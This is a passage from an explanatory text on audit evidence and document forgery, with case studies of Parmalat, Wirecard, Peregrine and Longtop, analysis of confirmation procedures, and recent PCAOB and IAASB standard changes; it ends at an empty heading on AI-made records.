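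There is less evidence on auditors themselves. University of Illinois News Bureau's *Experienced auditors better at fraud detection after a simple cue* describes an experiment by Mark Peecher and Jessen Hobson in which auditors judged chief executives' honesty from their speech. Experienced auditors were less accurate about companies later linked to fraud, unless the researchers had first told them to listen for signs of guilt in the voice. That cue helped, but warnings did not help people match faces, so it's hard to say whether telling auditors to expect forgeries would raise *d* for documents, though it would be easy to try.

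### Testing every record

Software that tests every entry in a ledger removes sampling risk, but a false record can still pass the test.

Suppose the wholesaler's auditor has software that compares each of the 40,000 sales entries with its invoice, delivery note and payment. If someone has invented 400 of the sales and forged matching papers for each, all 400 pass. A person might notice something wrong with the fiftieth forged delivery note, but a rule that accepts the first will accept all the others like it. If there is a 20 percent chance that the forger's method satisfies the rule, testing all 40,000 entries gives an 80 percent chance of detection, only four percentage points more than testing a sample of 300.

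Software can compare all the records with each other as well as check each one separately. Suppose 400 of 40,000 sales entries are false, and the forger has attached to each a genuine invoice from another sale, so that 400 invoices each support two entries. Each invoice would pass inspection on its own. An auditor who examines a random sample would notice the reuse only if the sample included both entries that share an invoice. With 300 entries, the chance of drawing at least one such pair is about 2 percent, and the auditor would need about 3,500 entries to raise it to 95 percent. A program that lists every invoice number appearing twice would find all 400.

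Comparing totals gives the same advantage. If the wholesaler's books show sales of 100,000 pumps, and the stock records show only 97,000 available to sell, 3,000 of the sales can't have taken place as recorded. No sample of sales entries would reveal this, even if the auditor examined each one perfectly. PwC's courier numbers are another example, since each may look unremarkable until someone compares it with the rest.

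So cross-matching can raise *d* from zero to near certainty against a forger who is careless about consistency. The forger has to keep many records in agreement at once, which is much harder when other people control some of them. Someone who controls the sales, stock and purchase records can also invent purchases of 3,000 pumps to make the totals agree.

Software also helps by choosing which records a person should read. Suppose a program flags 90 percent of the wholesaler's 400 false entries and wrongly flags 2 percent of the genuine ones. It then flags 1,152 entries, of which 31 percent are false. An auditor who recognises only one false record in ten would need to read 95 flagged entries for a 95 percent chance of exposing the fraud, compared with 2,995 entries drawn from the whole ledger.

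This gain depends on the program flagging false entries more often than genuine ones. A forger who learns its rules can keep the false entries out of the flagged group, much as HealthSouth's staff kept theirs below the amount that the auditors questioned. If the auditor then reads only flagged entries, they will see none of the false ones.

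## Forged evidence at Parmalat and Wirecard

HealthSouth's staff kept each false asset below the amount that drew the auditors' attention. Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, instead recorded €3.95 billion of non-existent cash and securities in a single bank account. Wirecard, a German payments company, reported €1.9 billion in trustee accounts that its auditor could not trace. Auditors examine items of this size individually, and did so in both cases. They accepted Parmalat's balance in full, and Wirecard's trustee accounts for several years while the balance was growing.

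### Parmalat: a letter about €3.95 billion

Parmalat began as a family firm near Parma and borrowed heavily to become an international group. Its founder, Calisto Tanzi, was chairman and chief executive, and Fausto Tonna was finance director until the spring of 2003. Grant Thornton audited the group from 1990 to 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Judges Question Parmalat's Finance Directors, Auditor*. Italian law required a change of audit firm after nine years, so Deloitte took over. But Parmalat kept Grant Thornton as auditor of most of its offshore companies, according to Storelli's 2005 law review note, *Corporate Governance Failures*. Deloitte relied on Grant Thornton's work when it certified the whole group's accounts.

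One of the offshore companies was Bonlat Financing Corporation, a wholly owned subsidiary in the Cayman Islands. Parmalat claimed that Bonlat held €3.95 billion in cash and marketable securities at Bank of America in New York at the end of 2002. The group reported €4.2 billion in cash and similar assets, so this one account supposedly held nearly all of it.

The evidence for the account was a document dated 6 March 2003, apparently from Bank of America, which gave Bonlat's cash and securities at 31 December 2002 as about €3,950 million, according to l'Unità (2003). Grant Thornton obtained it while auditing Bonlat, according to Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole*. The SEC's *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A*, a summary of its first complaint against the company, alleges that the document was forged and that Bonlat's auditors relied on it when they certified the 2002 accounts.

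Storelli reports that Tonna testified that the forgers picked Bank of America at random and created the account with a scanner, a computer and a printer. The SEC's *First Amended Complaint* says Tonna admitted that all of Bonlat's assets were invented, along with its books and the statements for the bank account.

Parmalat's officials testified that the forgery was routine work. Bonlat's accounts had to be certified every quarter, they said. At the end of each quarter, Tonna and his colleagues estimated how much debt Bonlat had accumulated, another executive worked out what the group's financial targets required, and a small team produced documents to match. In one invented deal, Bonlat sold 300,000 tons of powdered milk, about 27 kilograms for every person in Cuba, to a Cuban state importer for $620 million.

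If Grant Thornton had written to Bank of America at an address it had found independently, the bank would presumably have given the same answer in March that it gave in December. The forged document therefore suggests that someone at Parmalat handled the request, that the request went to a false address, or that the auditors never sent one. Accountancy Age does not report who gave the document to Grant Thornton. The Independent's *'Immense chasm of debts' at Parmalat travel firm* reported an allegation that Grant Thornton failed at least eight times to send confirmation requests in its audits of Parmalat's subsidiaries. If that is true of Bonlat in 2003, there was no request for anyone at Parmalat to intercept.

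Deloitte, the group auditor, relied on Grant Thornton, and the lenders relied on the audited group accounts, so neither added evidence about the bank balance. All of them depended on the document of 6 March.

### The questions that exposed Parmalat

Parmalat's published accounts showed that it was borrowing heavily while reporting large amounts of cash. In April 2002 it issued a €306 million convertible bond at 6 percent when its books showed €1.4 billion in cash. In February 2003 it announced another bond and withdrew it after investors reacted badly. Consob, the Italian securities regulator, began to watch the group more closely.

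*Il caso Parmalat* (Di Staso, 2004) reports that Parmalat's accounts approved in March 2003 showed about €4 billion of liquid assets and about €7 billion of debt. When Consob asked for an explanation, Parmalat said that the cash supported its expansion and could earn more than the bonds cost. This answer did not seem absurd at the time. The rating agency Standard & Poor's later told a parliamentary inquiry that Parmalat had justified its borrowing on tax grounds and by the chance to extend the maturity of its debt, and that such practices were common among Italian and European companies (Italian Senate, *Sui rapporti tra il sistema delle imprese, i mercati finanziari*, 2004).

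American investors had asked similar questions in 2001. According to the SEC's amended complaint, Parmalat told them its finance director had confirmed that most of the cash was in "high quality investments in solid European jurisdictions". Less than two years later, the group claimed to hold almost all of the cash in New York for a Cayman company.

Consob kept asking, and in October 2003 it learned of Epicurum, a Cayman investment fund in which Parmalat said it had put more than €490 million. Deloitte refused to certify Parmalat's financial statements that month. According to Storelli, this refusal eventually led to the discovery of the fraud. Parmalat promised to withdraw its money from the fund by 4 December and use it to repay bonds. The fund then asked for another week, and on 9 December Parmalat's board announced that it could not recover the investment.

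The SEC alleges that on the same day, Tanzi and his son met representatives of a New York advisory firm to discuss a buyout. When one of the representatives remarked that the accounts showed a large amount of cash, the son allegedly replied that the cash was not there and that Parmalat really had only €500 million.

Under pressure from Consob, Grant Thornton finally asked Bank of America about Bonlat's account. The bank replied in a three-line fax that it had no account in Bonlat's name and that the document of 6 March was not authentic.

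Accounts of the scandal disagree about when this happened. Storelli dates the fax to 9 December in one place, and in another says that Grant Thornton asked the bank on 19 December. The second date is too late, because Parmalat announced the bank's denial that morning in a statement quoted by DairyReporter's *More revelations plunge Parmalat deeper into crisis* (2003). Taipei Times (2003) reported that the bank had told Grant Thornton on the Wednesday of that week, 17 December. If the fax came on 9 December, the news stayed private for ten days, although Grant Thornton said that it informed Consob and the prosecutors immediately. The bank therefore most likely replied on 17 December. According to l'Unità, Parmalat heard the news from Consob.

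Italian authorities arrested Tanzi on 27 December, and Parmalat was insolvent by the end of the month. After investigators examined the books, the SEC's amended complaint put the group's net worth at minus €11.2 billion, compared with the €2.1 billion Parmalat had reported. The false bank account explained less than a third of that gap. Parmalat had also hidden debts, for example by recording a €3.3 billion debt repurchase that never happened.

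### What the courts decided about Parmalat

The SEC's account of the fraud consists of allegations that no American court tested at trial. Parmalat settled the case without admitting or denying them (SEC 2004).

The claims about the auditors come mostly from people who had confessed to the fraud. Tonna and Parmalat's internal accountant, Gianfranco Bocchi, testified that the chairman of Grant Thornton's Italian firm and the lead partner on the audit knew Parmalat's true condition and helped set up its schemes. Another former finance director said the two partners came up with the idea of creating Bonlat. Police detained both men on suspicion of this, and both denied fraud. The executives had an interest in sharing the blame, so their testimony needs support from other evidence.

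A Milan court sentenced Parmalat's founder, Calisto Tanzi, to ten years in prison for market manipulation, obstructing regulators and complicity with the auditors in false statements, Blitz Quotidiano reported. It also fined Italaudit, the new name of Grant Thornton's former Italian firm, €240,000 and ordered the confiscation of more than €455,000. It acquitted the other defendants, including former Bank of America officials. In a separate case, a court in Parma sentenced Tanzi to 18 years for fraudulent bankruptcy and criminal conspiracy, according to Blitz Quotidiano. Both were first-instance judgments.

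Parliament's inquiry had reached a more cautious conclusion in March 2004. It found that people inside the company had forged documents over a long period, and that ineffective internal and external controls had made this possible. It said those responsible for checking the accounts might have been negligent or complicit, but left that question to the courts.

The Milan judgment makes it harder to describe Parmalat as a case of honest auditors deceived by a good forgery. It does not show how Grant Thornton received the letter of 6 March or who in the firm knew it was false. Parmalat's administrator accused Deloitte's Italian firm of ignoring warnings about Bonlat from Deloitte offices in other countries, but executives testified that Parmalat had set up Bonlat partly to hide transactions from Deloitte.

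### Wirecard: trustees in Singapore and the Philippines

Wirecard, a card payment processor based in Aschheim, near Munich, joined Germany's leading share index in 2018. It said it earned much of its profit in countries where it had no licence of its own, through partner firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. Wirecard's commissions from these partners supposedly went into bank accounts that a trustee held as security. Its auditor, EY, therefore had to establish how much money a bank was holding for the trustee on Wirecard's behalf.

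The trustee was at first a firm in Singapore, and EY obtained confirmations from it. During the audit of the 2016 annual accounts, the trustee sent a second email correcting its reply. In June 2020 the Financial Times reported that EY had gone three years without asking the Singapore bank directly about the accounts, and had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. EY approved Wirecard's annual accounts for all three years, 2016 to 2018.

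In October 2019 the Financial Times published internal documents suggesting that much of the partner business was fictitious. Wirecard's supervisory board hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not determine whether the partners' revenue from 2016 to 2018 existed. It had not received the transaction data it needed from the partners, and it lacked adequate evidence for about €1 billion that the trustee accounts had supposedly received.

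By then Wirecard had a new trustee, a lawyer in Manila, and said the money was at two Philippine banks, BDO Unibank and Bank of the Philippine Islands. EY, now auditing the 2019 accounts, asked for a test transfer of €440 million from the trustee accounts to a Wirecard account in Germany, in four payments of €110 million. The money never arrived.

In June 2020 both banks told EY the documents bearing their names were false. BDO said one of its employees appeared to have produced a false certificate, and Bank of the Philippine Islands suspended an assistant manager. On 18 June Wirecard announced that EY had not found sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion in trustee accounts, about a quarter of the group's total assets. Four days later Wirecard said the money probably did not exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency.

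Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, went on trial in Munich in December 2022 and denies the charges. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran the Dubai subsidiary and became the prosecution's main witness, testified that the partner business was a fiction. Braun says the business was real and that others diverted the money without his knowledge. The court had not reached a verdict by the end of 2025. Jan Marsalek, the executive responsible for the Asian business, fled in June 2020. In a separate civil case in 2022, a Munich court declared Wirecard's accounts for 2017 and 2018 void.

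Martin Wambach, an auditor who investigated for the German parliamentary committee on Wirecard, concluded in 2021 that EY had missed signs of fraud, had not fully applied professional standards and had relied on verbal assurances from executives on important points. In 2023 the German audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed and other public-interest companies. Investors and Wirecard's insolvency administrator have sued EY for damages. EY has argued that Wirecard was an elaborate fraud involving several parties in different countries, and that even a thorough audit might not have uncovered it.

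### Why a larger sample would not have helped

An auditor who picked one euro at random from Parmalat's €4.2 billion of reported cash would have landed on Bonlat's account 94 percent of the time, and two evenly spaced picks would always have included it. Eleven euros picked at random from Wirecard's total assets would have included at least one from the trustee accounts 96 percent of the time.

Once the false balance is in the sample, the chance of detecting it depends only on the recognition probability *d*. If Grant Thornton had examined another 10,000 records elsewhere in the group, it would still have accepted the €3.95 billion based on the same document.

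Examining more of Bonlat's own records would help if the auditor had an independent chance of recognising each false one. If Tonna's admission is right, every asset in Bonlat was invented, so *p* was 1 and every record in any sample was false. Suppose the auditor's chance of recognising each false record was only one in ten. Then 29 records would give a 95 percent chance of recognising at least one. An auditor who examined 29 in each of the four annual audits from 1999 to 2002 would have about a 1 in 200,000 chance of missing the fraud.

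Grant Thornton did not report the fraud in any of those years, so those assumptions can't describe what happened. Either the auditors examined very few of Bonlat's records, or they had almost no chance of recognising a false one, or whatever made them accept one record made them accept the rest. The executives' testimony would explain the third possibility, since an auditor who knows the records are false will accept all of them. A more innocent explanation is that the same few people made all the documents and knew what the auditors would accept.

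The evidence that exposed the two frauds differed from the earlier evidence mainly in who supplied it.

| Balance | Evidence | Who supplied it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parmalat, €3.95 billion | Document of 6 March 2003 | Forgers inside Parmalat | Auditor accepted it |
| Parmalat, €3.95 billion | Fax of December 2003 | Bank of America | No such account |
| Wirecard, 2016 to 2018 | Confirmations and screenshots | Trustee and Wirecard | Auditor accepted them |
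| Wirecard, €1.9 billion | Replies of June 2020 | Two Philippine banks | Documents were false |

In both frauds, someone also asked for money instead of documents. Parmalat had to turn its Epicurum investment into cash, and Wirecard had to have €440 million moved to Germany. Neither could do so, although both had produced documents for years. A company can pass a payment test by borrowing the money for a few days. Borrowing €440 million at short notice is hard for a company under suspicion, but a test of €100,000 would have shown almost nothing.

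### Were these just badly performed audits?

Writing to a bank to confirm a large balance is one of the oldest audit procedures. If Grant Thornton and EY had used it properly, they would have found the false balances years earlier. One could therefore argue that these cases show nothing about the limits of auditing.

For Parmalat, the record supports most of this objection. Grant Thornton asked Bank of America directly and learned the truth from a three-line fax. The forgery was crude and could succeed only while nobody asked the bank. Nothing suggests that asking in March would have been difficult.

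The case against EY is also strong, but the evidence is less simple. EY did receive replies from outside Wirecard, since the trustee was a separate firm. An auditor could therefore have recorded an external confirmation without obtaining any evidence from the bank that was supposed to hold the money. In Manila, even a certificate from a bank branch would have misled an auditor, because by the banks' own account some of their employees were involved with the false documents. Ordinary procedure would probably have exposed the fraud, but only if the auditor asked a reliable source, such as the bank's head office.

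KPMG had a specific mandate to investigate the disputed business, months to do so and good reason to be suspicious. It still did not conclude that the money was missing, only that it could not verify that the money existed, which was correct given the evidence it had. An auditor who treats missing evidence as a failure to verify can refuse to approve the accounts without first proving a forgery.

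Even if the failures at Parmalat and Wirecard were failures of procedure, the confidence figure attached to a sample is still unreliable, because it assumes that the auditor will recognize every false record in the sample. Looking at a letter supplied by the client and asking the bank therefore lead to the same sample size and the same stated confidence, although the probability of recognizing a false record is near zero with the first test and near 1 with the second.

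Better procedure does not help if the auditor is part of the fraud. The Milan judgment against Tanzi for complicity with the auditors suggests that this happened at Parmalat, and a partner who knows that an account is fictitious can choose not to write to the bank. Parmalat's accounts became better evidence only when Consob, which had no stake in the audit, insisted on asking about them.

Parmalat and Wirecard are limited evidence that direct confirmation nearly always works, because both frauds became known when somebody eventually asked the right institution and it answered truthfully. If a bank employee forged a reply and the bank's head office never heard of the request, or if a company found the cash to repay its creditors before anyone asked again, the fraud would not be on record. Some forged balances are exposed as soon as an auditor asks the bank, but the known cases can't be used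 to estimate how many others would go undetected.

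## What makes evidence independent of the record-keeper

Parmalat's forgers could produce a document in Bank of America's name, but they could not alter the fax the bank later sent to the auditors. An auditor can tell such documents apart, without yet knowing which is true, by asking who could have changed each one on its way to the audit file.

Evidence is independent of the record-keeper if neither the record-keeper nor anyone acting for it could have made, altered or replaced the evidence before the auditor read it. The definition is based on opportunity because auditors can usually trace a document's route and see who could have tampered with it, but they seldom learn whether anyone did.

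Evidence can be independent of one record-keeper but not of another. The online shop's refund agent can't edit the payment system's entries, so they are independent of the agent. If the shop's finance manager has administrator rights over that system, the entries aren't independent of the shop, and an auditor suspicious of the manager needs the bank's own list of refunds.

Independence also depends on the claim. The builder's statement to the auditor that it owed €4,800 on 31 March is independent evidence of the debt. It is not evidence of whether a manager at the wholesaler approved the price, because the builder doesn't know that.

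Independent evidence can still be wrong. Some of the savers in Sauls's study signed for false balances, even though nobody at the credit union persuaded them to. Independence stops the record-keeper from choosing what the auditor sees, but the recognition probability *d* still depends on how careful the outsider is.

### One payment, three kinds of evidence

An auditor checking that the builder's €4,800 reached the wholesaler's bank in April would find the same line in three kinds of evidence.

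| Evidence | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|
| The paper statement that the bank posted to the wholesaler | Bank staff, and anyone at the wholesaler who handles the post |
| A scan or PDF of that statement in the wholesaler's files | The same people, and anyone who has been able to edit the files since |
| A statement that the bank sends straight to the auditor | Bank staff, and anyone who can pose as the bank or redirect its reply |

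Only the third of these can be independent of the wholesaler, although the information in all three came from outside the company. A paper original is harder to alter than a PDF, but the wholesaler can throw it away and print another.

According to the PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024), the reliability of evidence under American rules depends on its nature and source and on the circumstances in which the auditor obtains it, including whether the company provided it and whether the company's controls over it work. Until that release amended them, the rules did not specify what auditors should do about information that a company had received from outside and passed on to the auditor electronically.

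Evidence can pass through the company's hands and stay independent if the company cannot change it undetected. Some senders attach a digital signature, a code computed from the file with a key that only the sender holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and the check fails if a single character of the file has changed. A signed bank statement could sit in the wholesaler's archive for a year and still be independent evidence, provided the auditor gets the public key from the bank and not from the wholesaler. The wholesaler could still withhold the signed statements for the account with the overdraft.

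### A confirmation request, step by step

Suppose the wholesaler reports holding €6 million at a bank, and the auditor writes to the bank to confirm it. The wholesaler can interfere at every step.

| Step | How a dishonest firm can interfere | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The auditor chooses the accounts and writes the questions | Leaves a bank off the list or gets a question dropped | Look for other banks in payment records, and keep every question |
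| 2. The firm authorises the bank to answer | Stalls, and learns which bank the auditor will ask | Treat delay or refusal as a finding |
| 3. The auditor finds the bank's address | Supplies a false one | Look the address up elsewhere |
| 4. The request travels to the bank | Offers to post it | Send it without the firm's help |
| 5. A bank employee looks up the balance and answers | Uses an accomplice, or talks the employee into a figure | Ask a second office that the firm did not choose |
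| 6. The reply travels to the auditor | Intercepts it, or sends a false one first | Call the bank back on a number found independently |
| 7. The auditor compares the reply with the books | Explains the difference away, or produces a "corrected" reply | Take the difference back to the bank |

If each of the seven steps were 95 percent safe and the failures were unrelated, the whole chain would be safe about 70 percent of the time. A dishonest firm can do better than chance, because it needs to break only one step and can look for the weakest.

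The addresses in a sample need particular care, because a false customer file can make every letter useless as a check. Suppose 1 percent of the wholesaler's sales are to invented customers, and the forger answers any letter sent to an address in the customer file. An auditor sends 300 letters but looks up only 30 of the addresses, picked at random, in an outside source such as a company register. The other 270 letters cannot expose the forgery. The chance of detection is 26 percent, the same as for a sample of 30, and it reaches 95 percent only if the auditor looks up all 300 addresses.

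A forger may not need to answer the auditor's request. When a customer doesn't reply, the auditor sends a reminder and then turns to other evidence, typically the invoice, the shipping papers and any later payment. The invoice and shipping papers often come from the firm's own files, so silence can move the auditor from independent evidence to evidence that the firm controls. Silence is also too common to stand out. In Sauls's test at the Chicago bank, about half of the borrowers with a correct balance had sent no written reply after one request. At that rate, three invented customers among 300 would be hidden among roughly 150 silent ones.

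An auditor can treat customers who don't reply as a separate group and check each one against a record the firm can't write, such as the bank's record of who paid. If the auditor instead replaces them with customers who do reply, any invented customers among them drop out of the sample.

### A post office box, a bank branch and imitation domains

Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker in Cedar Falls, Iowa, had to keep its customers' money in separate bank accounts. Its founder, Russell Wasendorf, was taking the money and forging bank statements. In a July 2012 confession, which federal investigators quoted in the criminal case, he wrote that the forgeries had begun nearly twenty years earlier. He alone at the company saw the real statements from U.S. Bank, and he made false ones within hours of receiving them.

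When auditors and regulators began writing to the bank, Wasendorf rented a post office box in the bank's name and printed the box's address on his false statements. He collected the requests from the box, typed in the balance he needed, forged a bank officer's signature and posted the form back. The American futures regulator, the CFTC, alleged that Peregrine claimed to have about $220 million at the bank when it had only about $5 million.

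An auditor who received one of these forms could have filed it as a reply obtained directly from a bank. By the definition above it wasn't independent, because the address came from a statement Wasendorf had made. Asking again did not necessarily help. According to press reports in 2012, the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry body that supervised Peregrine, had received a reply the year before that put the balance below $10 million. A second message soon afterwards put it above $200 million, and the fraud went on for another year. The discrepancy would have justified calling the bank on a number that hadn't come from Peregrine.

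In 2012 the NFA started moving brokers to an electronic system that sent confirmation requests directly to banks. Wasendorf could no longer supply the address, since the system had its own contacts at each bank. On 9 July, as the change reached Peregrine, he tried to kill himself and left a confession. A court sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

At Longtop Financial Technologies, a Chinese maker of banking software with shares listed in New York, the confirmation process probably failed inside the banks. Deloitte's Chinese firm resigned as auditor in May 2011, and Longtop published the resignation letter. Deloitte had received confirmations of Longtop's bank balances but also decided to visit some of the banks. Bank staff said that earlier confirmations were false, that some transactions did not appear in the bank's records, and that Longtop had large loans missing from both the confirmations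 and Longtop's books.

The letter doesn't identify who produced the false replies. Press reports at the time suggested that employees at local bank branches had helped. If so, a reply could have come from a real branch, on the bank's own paper and signed by one of its employees, and still have been Longtop's work. Evidence is therefore not independent if it comes from someone acting for the record-keeper, even if that person works for another organization.

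Deloitte began a second round of confirmations on 17 May. According to the letter, within hours Longtop's officials had called banks to say that Deloitte was not the company's auditor, seized confirmation papers on bank premises and taken some of the auditors' files. Three days later the chairman told a Deloitte partner that there was fake cash on the books because there had been fake revenue in the past. The obstruction was evidence that Longtop could not control the banks' answers in the second round, because otherwise it would have had no need to interfere.

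The allegations in the third case were still unproven when The Wall Street Journal reported them in October 2025. HPS Investment Partners, a private lender owned by BlackRock, and other lenders were trying to recover more than $500 million from companies belonging to Bankim Brahmbhatt, a telecoms entrepreneur. The loans were secured by money that telecoms customers supposedly owed those companies, and the lenders claimed that many of these debts were invented. Brahmbhatt's lawyer told the newspaper that his client disputed the claims.

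The lenders had relied on emails in which customers appeared to confirm their invoices. In the summer of 2025, an HPS employee noticed that some of the emails came from domains that imitated those of real telecoms companies. A later check allegedly found that every customer email supplied to verify invoices over the previous two years was fake. One of the supposed customers, a Belgian carrier, told HPS it had not sent the messages.

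Ordinary email security doesn't catch this, because it checks whether a message really came from the domain in the sender's address, and a forger who has registered a domain with one extra letter passes that check. The reader has to know the right domain from a source other than the borrower. A program could compare the domains of all confirming emails with the customers' published ones in seconds, and could also list any domain registered long after the customer went into business. Neither check would catch a forger with access to a real customer's mailbox. To detect that, the auditor would need to telephone someone else at the customer.

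### Evidence that requires something to happen

Forging a letter takes the same few minutes whether it reports €4,800 or €3.95 billion. If the auditor asks to see an event instead, such as a payment, faking it costs more as the claim gets larger. A firm that holds €440 million can transfer it for little more than a bank fee, but a firm that doesn't would have to obtain the money first.

But borrowing €440 million for three days at 10 percent annual interest costs only about €360,000, so a healthy-looking firm with a friendly lender might pass the test that Wirecard failed. To make this harder, the auditor can give little notice, look for large receipts shortly before the test, and check whether the money leaves shortly afterward.

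Testing accounts one after another can also fail to detect missing money. Suppose a firm reports €50 million in each of five accounts but has only €50 million in total. If the auditor tests one account a week by requesting a transfer of its balance, the firm can move the same money from account to account and pass all five tests. If the auditor requests all five transfers on the same morning, the firm needs €250 million to pass.

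Even a small transfer can show that an account exists and that the firm can operate it, if the auditor chooses an unusual amount, such as €3,417.29, and the money arrives within the hour at a bank that reports directly to the auditor.

Customers' payments are evidence of the same kind, and auditors commonly check whether a debt recorded at year-end was paid afterwards. A bank's record of the payment is independent evidence that money arrived, but not that a customer sent it. The wholesaler could send €1 million a month to a company that a friend controls, which returns it each month as payment for invented sales. Over a year the same €1 million would support €12 million of false revenue. To detect this, the auditor would also need to look at outgoing payments, where a matching €12 million must appear under another name, perhaps as purchases or loans.

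A finished building is expensive to fake in the same way, provided the client can't steer the auditor towards finished buildings, as Evergrande could.

### The American rules

A new version of *AS 2310*, the PCAOB's standard on confirmation, applies to audits of companies listed in the United States for fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. For cash held by a third party, the auditor must either obtain a confirmation or get equally direct evidence by reading the information in the third party's own systems. The same requirement applies to money that customers owe, but the auditor may use other procedures where neither is feasible.

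Auditors have direct access only when they access the records themselves. Wasendorf wrote that he had learned to falsify online bank statements and that regulators accepted them. An auditor who watches a client's employee bring up records on a screen is seeing evidence that the client could have prepared.

Under the standard, the auditor must control the process by choosing the items, sending the requests and receiving the replies. The company's internal auditors may not do any of this. If the auditor uses an electronic intermediary, as the NFA did, the auditor must consider whether its controls protect messages against interception and alteration, and whether the company could override those controls. The auditor also may not rely solely on negative confirmations, which are letters that ask for a reply only if the customer disagrees. An invented customer never disagrees, so the recognition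 probability of these letters is zero for invented customers.

These rules cover steps 1, 4 and 6 of the procedure fairly well. They are weaker on step 5, because an auditor can follow every rule about sending and receiving and still get a false answer if the bank employee who replies is an accomplice.

For most sampled records, the auditor looks at a customer's purchase order or a shipping document, usually as a file that the company supplies, and does not get a confirmation. The PCAOB added paragraph .10A to *AS 1105* for such files. It requires the auditor to understand where the company got the file and to test either the file or the controls over it, which comes close to determining who could have changed the evidence.

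The Center for Audit Quality (2025), which represents American auditors of public companies, asked the PCAOB in July to postpone the paragraph by a year. It argued that the requirement's purpose was unclear, that auditors could interpret it in a way that added significant cost without matching benefit, and that conversations with PCAOB staff were no substitute for written guidance available to every firm and inspector. It quoted Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, who had said the standard "could be very expensive". The SEC had approved the change on the understanding that auditors could still adjust their testing to the risk, and had encouraged the PCAOB to explain how.

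The PCAOB kept the date on which paragraph .10A takes effect, for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, but relaxed the testing requirement. Under its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), an auditor may weigh the risk of misstatement, the importance of the information and the results of other procedures. If the auditor concludes that there is no more than a remote possibility that someone modified the information enough to make it unreliable, the PCAOB will not treat the lack of separate testing as a breach. The auditor must still understand the source and the company's process, take due care and document the work.

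The concession is reasonable for most companies, because testing thousands of delivery notes for edits would be expensive and usually find nothing. But the auditor's judgement that tampering is a remote possibility covers every file in the sample. If it is wrong, all the files fail together and a larger sample doesn't help, as with the probability *q* for a forger whose method passes every check.

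Testing for changes also does little to expose a file with no outside original. Suppose the wholesaler's sales manager invents a customer and saves a purchase order in its name. The file has not changed since the company first stored it, so comparing the stored versions finds nothing. The auditor would have to catch the fraud by asking which outside party sent the order and how it arrived. An email log that the manager cannot edit might show this. Testing controls has a similar weakness if the people who run them are the ones under suspicion.

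### From "may accept as genuine" to checking authenticity

Auditors in most other countries follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes. For years *ISA 240*, the standard on fraud, said that auditors "may accept records and documents as genuine" unless they had reason to believe the contrary. They had to investigate further if conditions during the audit suggested that a document might not be authentic.

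The IAASB has deleted the first of these rules and kept the second. *ISA 240 (Revised), The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud* (IAASB, 2025) includes the change and takes effect for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, though the board encourages countries to adopt it earlier. The board also removed a reference to the auditor's past experience of management's honesty, so that auditors approach each audit with what *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (IAASB, 2025) calls a "fresh pair of eyes".

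In the consultation, accounting firms and professional bodies objected to the deletion. They argued that the sentence stated a foundation of auditing, and feared that readers would take its removal as creating a new duty to establish that documents are authentic. Regulators thought the board had not gone far enough, because the same permission remained in *ISA 200*, the standard on the overall aims of an audit.

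The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), in which the board's staff explain the decision, supports the firms' reading of the duty. Auditors still don't have to design procedures to look for signs of forgery. The board also rejected a proposal to require a "suspicious mindset", and declined to use stronger words such as "challenge", to avoid blurring the line between an ordinary audit and a forensic one.

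The revised rule will probably have little immediate effect on detection. The duty to investigate begins when the auditor notices something wrong, and *d* measures the chance of noticing. If an auditor sees something odd in one forged invoice in ten, the rule requires an investigation of only that one. It may still help slightly by making it harder to defend an auditor who noticed identical courier numbers and carried on.

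In August 2026 the IAASB proposed a larger change when it published a draft of *ISA 500*, its standard on audit evidence, as part of the package described in its *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*. Comments are open until 15 December 2026. *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from the Australian standard-setter, the AUASB, summarises the proposals. Auditors would have to evaluate the reliability of information, which they now only have to consider. The draft names five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Auditors would also have to obtain evidence about reliability, by testing controls or in some other way.

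The same package would remove from *ISA 200* the permission to accept documents as genuine. The Public Interest Oversight Board (PIOB), which oversees the IAASB's work, supports this change. It points out that several recent major scandals involved auditors' failures in dealing with falsified documents, and that people now expect an audit to include some procedures against such falsification.

Under the draft, auditors would decide which of the five attributes are significant for a given test, and they would not have to consider the authenticity of every document. Sampling could make authenticity checks manageable. If an auditor examines 300 invoices and traces a random 59 to the suppliers, and the suppliers recognise all 59, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of invoices are forged, assuming that the suppliers are real and answer carefully. Examining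 the other 241 adds nothing to that conclusion if the forgeries are good enough to pass inspection.

Tracing documents to their source costs money. In its consultation paper *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026), New Zealand's XRB expects extra work in some audits where auditors have to obtain evidence about reliability, and proportionately higher costs for small practices. The firms that objected to the change in *ISA 240* are likely to object again.

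None of this will apply soon. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final *ISA 500* for the last quarter of 2027, and the board proposes that it take effect at least 18 months after approval. Companies whose financial year is the calendar year would probably first be affected in 2030. A revision of *ISA 505*, the international standard on confirmations, is due for completion in early 2028.

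Another part of the package could instead reduce independent evidence. Auditors currently have to test the figures directly, not just the controls, for every material class of transactions and balance, however low they judge the risk. The draft of *ISA 330*, the standard on responding to risks, would let them rely on tests of controls alone for accounts outside the upper range of risk, if those controls reduce the risk enough. The record-keeper runs the controls, so an auditor who tests nothing else may end up with no independent evidence about the account. Bank balances are easy to rate as low risk because they are simple to state and involve little estimation, yet the largest false items at Parmalat and Wirecard were bank balances.

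## How records made by AI systems differ from records made by people

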